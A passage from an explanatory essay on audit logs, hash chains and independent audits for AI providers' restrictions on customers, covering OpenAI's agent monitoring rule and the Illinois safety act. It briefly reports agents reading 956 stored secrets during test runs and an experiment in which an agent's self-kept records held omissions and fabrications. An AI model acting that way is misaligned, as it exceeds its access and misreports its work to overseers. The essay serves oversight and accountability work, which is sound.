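|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 09:31 |
| Control | Block on cybersecurity requests |
| Scope | One of Alder's 12 API keys |
| Evidence | 340 flagged requests, stored in a sealed file |
| Stated reason | Suspected use of stolen passwords against a hospital |
| Approver | Duty officer, under the 24-hour emergency power |
| Expiry | Tuesday, 09:31 |

At 11:00 the head of the provider's coding tool asks the compliance officer to suspend Alder's whole account. The officer refuses, because the other 11 keys show nothing unusual, but extends the block on the first key until Thursday. Entry 42 records the extension, entry 43 records the request and the refusal, and entry 41 is left unedited.

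On Tuesday Alder discovers that someone has stolen an employee's key, cancels it and creates a new one. The second compliance officer confirms that the old key no longer works, checks a sample of requests made with the new one and lifts the block on Wednesday at 10:00. Entry 44 records what the officer checked. Alder receives the reason, the dates and an address for complaints.

If the head of the coding tool had been able to approve the suspension, Alder could have lost all 12 keys over a real attack that justified a much smaller restriction. The scope field lets an auditor notice that a restriction is too broad without having to know anyone's motives.

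*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes similar records for the whole life of a model. Its design would record each approval, or waiver of a normal control, as a separate event with an owner, a rationale, a scope, any conditions and links to the evidence. It would also record who has the authority to roll a model back and who later looked at the records, so a manager who opened Alder's file without a reason would leave a trace.

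OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a similar process with one of the company's own models. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, which was built for long tasks, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. Staff turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

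A provider facing a lawsuit might want to improve an old entry, for example by widening the evidence against Alder. A hash chain makes such a change visible. A hash, the kind of short code that Anthropic published for unrepaired software flaws, changes completely if anyone alters the text behind it. In a chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

code of entry 42 = hash(text of entry 42 + code of entry 41)

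If someone rewrites entry 41, its code changes and no longer matches entry 42. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, built a chain of this kind that takes tens of microseconds per event and detected every change in 2,000 randomised trials. At 50 microseconds each, a million entries would take 50 seconds of computing.

But a provider that controls the whole log can rewrite entry 41 and recalculate every later code, leaving no visible break in the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that outsiders still have to trust an operator who runs the log alone. The remedy is to send the latest code regularly to someone outside the company. If an auditor received the code of entry 60 on Friday, the recalculated code for that entry will not match it. With daily deliveries, the provider could rewrite undetected only the entries added since the last delivery, about a day's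 worth at most.

### What the log leaves out

A hash chain protects the entries in it, but it cannot reveal that an entry was never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into records that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over those records exposed none of the 28, while a log kept outside the software exposed all of them.

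Zhao's method is to fix the claim, the period, the records and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence. A provider might claim that a compliance officer approved every suspension over 24 hours in March. One long suspension without an approval disproves this, provided the approval records are complete. Confirming the claim is harder because the auditor must be sure of having seen every suspension. If a server failure has destroyed a week of records, the auditor should report that the claim can't be decided and name the missing records.

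An auditor therefore needs a second record that the incident team does not write. The system that receives customers' requests could log every active block, and the auditor could check that each block in that log appears in the audit log, and vice versa. Customers also keep error messages, which the provider cannot delete. These messages would help reveal an unlogged suspension, but not a hidden change like Anthropic's first limit on Fable 5. To expose a hidden change, the request system would have to log which version or modification of the model produced each answer.

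The log should also include alarms the provider did not act on. Suppose the provider blocks Alder whenever a classifier flags its requests, but ignores the same alarms about a customer that does not compete with the provider. Every entry about Alder would be accurate and cite a real danger. An auditor could detect the unfairness only by comparing those entries with the alarms the provider had ignored.

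No field in a record can show a motive that people keep to themselves. Two managers can agree on the phone to hurt a rival and then wait for a genuine alarm before acting. Zhao similarly argues that a record can show that a person approved an action, but not what they understood or intended.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions of agents and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity by default. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent could run for an hour after monitoring detected the problem.

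This would still be a large improvement on the response in July. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs responsible at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented this, but staff did not yet know what to pause because they connected the alert to those tests only later. OpenAI is building tools to stop all runs of a given type at once.

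eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. OpenAI pays for that extra computing power, and a mistaken pause would interrupt its own research, which the agents are doing. The company therefore has little to gain by misusing the rule.

That would change if a provider applied the same default to its customers. Suppose customers' accounts set off 1,000 alarms a month, 900 of them false, and staff can clear only half of the false ones within 30 minutes. The provider would then pause 450 innocent accounts a month, and could choose to clear alarms on its rivals' accounts last. For customers, a flag should lead to a narrow block with a short expiry, as in Alder's case. OpenAI already tells developers in *Misalignment monitoring* that its system can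 stop a conversation, but that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review.

### Published frameworks and the Illinois audit

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they look for and how they will respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European rules, covers systemic risk and cybersecurity. Favouring one customer over another falls outside the scope of both frameworks.

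These frameworks can call for a pause, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has followed its own rule. After the Hugging Face attack, experts told Fortune that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI was supposed to pause their development (Nolan, 2026). In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and said it was preparing a new version of the framework. Like the 30-minute rule, a pause in development mainly burdens the company that imposes it.

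The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

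NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a serious danger of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A suspension that ruins a competitor does not count. Developers must also publish any "generally applicable restrictions" on a new model's use. That requirement would cover a ban on building rival models, but probably not the closure of one rival's account.

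Still, the act gives an auditor two ways to examine commercial misuse. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the audit covers compliance with that ban. If a provider announced that it had cut off a rival to prevent a biological attack, the auditor could ask for the evidence. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, or claims about smaller dangers.

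The other way depends on the provider, which could write into its framework that sales staff may not approve safety restrictions. The auditor would then have a concrete rule to check, and a company that broke it would face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require such a promise, so a provider planning to misuse its controls would leave it out, but customers could ask for it before signing a contract.

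### Testing for unequal treatment

An auditor can also look for a pattern across many decisions. Suppose 200 security teams meet the published criteria for a trusted-access programme, and 40 of them have ties to the provider's rivals. The provider admits 20 of those 40 (50%) and 128 of the other 160 (80%).

Chance alone could produce some gap, so the auditor calculates a z-score, which compares the gap with the size of a typical chance difference:

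z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two admission rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall admission rate, 148 out of 200, or 74%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7.8 points, so z is about 3.9. If ties to rivals did not affect admission, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur roughly once in 10,000 times.

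| Rivals admitted | Others admitted | Gap | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 128 of 160 | 30 points | 3.9 |
| 2 of 4 | 128 of 160 | 30 points | 1.5 |

The second row has the same gap, but with only four applicants it is weak evidence. If each had an 80% chance of admission, two or fewer would get in about 18% of the time. Few companies build frontier models, so an auditor will often have four cases instead of 40. It is then better to read each file and compare it with the files of similar applicants whom the provider admitted.

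American telephone regulators used this kind of test in the 1990s. Bell Atlantic, now Verizon, had to give competitors fair access to its New York network before it could sell long-distance service there. When it ruled on the company's application, the FCC (1999), the federal communications regulator, compared how Bell Atlantic served its competitors with how it served its own retail customers. The FCC investigated further only if it found a statistically significant difference, and it then asked for an explanation before deciding whether the company had discriminated.

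Timing might explain the 30-point gap. Suppose all 40 rivals applied in June, when the provider was short of computing power, and so did 40 of the other teams, and 20 of those 40 got in. The remaining 120 teams applied in other months, and 108 got in. The provider would have admitted rivals and others at the same rate in June, and the gap would come entirely from when they applied. The FCC was also willing to consider competitors' own errors, recent improvement and whether a difference mattered commercially. It did not treat a gap on one measure as proof by itself. That is wise, because an auditor who checks 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm.

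If the gap remains after these checks, the auditor has good evidence of unequal treatment but still does not know the motive. The provider might want to weaken its rivals, or its reviewers might trust companies they already know. The reviewers might also fear that rivals will copy the model, but the published criteria should have included that concern.

A remedy can sometimes be provided without proof of motive. Under its *New York Performance Assurance Plan* (2006), Verizon credited competitors' bills when its reported service to them fell below agreed standards. An AI provider could similarly promise a new review by different staff to every rejected applicant in a group with an unexplained gap.

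However, this test can miss unfair treatment if the published criteria exclude any company that competes with the provider, because rivals then never enter the comparison and the rates may look fair. New York dealt with this by working out its measures with Bell Atlantic and Bell Atlantic's competitors. An auditor of AI access should check both whether each criterion reduces a danger and whether the provider applies it evenly.

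### Would this work under pressure?

During an attack, the duty officer can act alone for 24 hours and explain afterwards, so safety staff do not have to wait for a compliance officer. Under a similar exception for energy companies, network and marketing staff may share information needed to keep the system running and, in an emergency, record the exchange as soon as practicable afterwards. An auditor should check how often a provider uses its emergency power, since repeated 24-hour blocks on the same customer would let the provider avoid approval altogether.

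Outside review is hard to reconcile with keeping logs secret. A detailed log could teach attackers which behaviour sets off an alarm, but providers can also use this argument to withhold logs from people with a legitimate interest in them. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that OpenAI replied to two members of Congress about the July attack without giving them the logs. One of them, Greg Casar, called the refusal deeply concerning.

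Illinois's audit rules strike a reasonable compromise. The auditor sees unredacted material, if necessary only on the company's premises and without taking copies, while the public gets a redacted report that explains what kind of information is missing and why. The same approach would work for a restriction log. A provider could publish the number of suspensions, their average length and the share it reversed, and show its detection methods only to the auditor. Customers still could not challenge secret evidence directly, so the auditor should be able to reopen cases on their behalf.

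Whoever pays an auditor has some influence over the result. The Illinois act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. An auditor paid $2 million a year could lose $10 million over five years if a report cost it the job. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or by requiring fixed-term contracts that the developer cannot end early.

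Auditors may also be scarce. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act describes a profession that does not yet exist. The NYU centre expects the law to help create that profession before 2028. Checking whether a restriction had an approver and an expiry date takes ordinary auditing skills, so this could start sooner than a technical review of safeguards.

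A government can override the arrangement, as the Commerce Department did in June when it ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. No compliance officer could lawfully have refused that order. The Illinois act would not help, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

The log would still separate a government's decision from the provider's. Staff would record who gave the order, its legal basis and its exact scope, and list any wider restriction as the company's choice. Anthropic's cutoff of American users in June would have been logged as the company's own decision. If the government required secrecy, staff could seal the entry and send only its hash to the auditor, so a court could later confirm that nobody had changed it.
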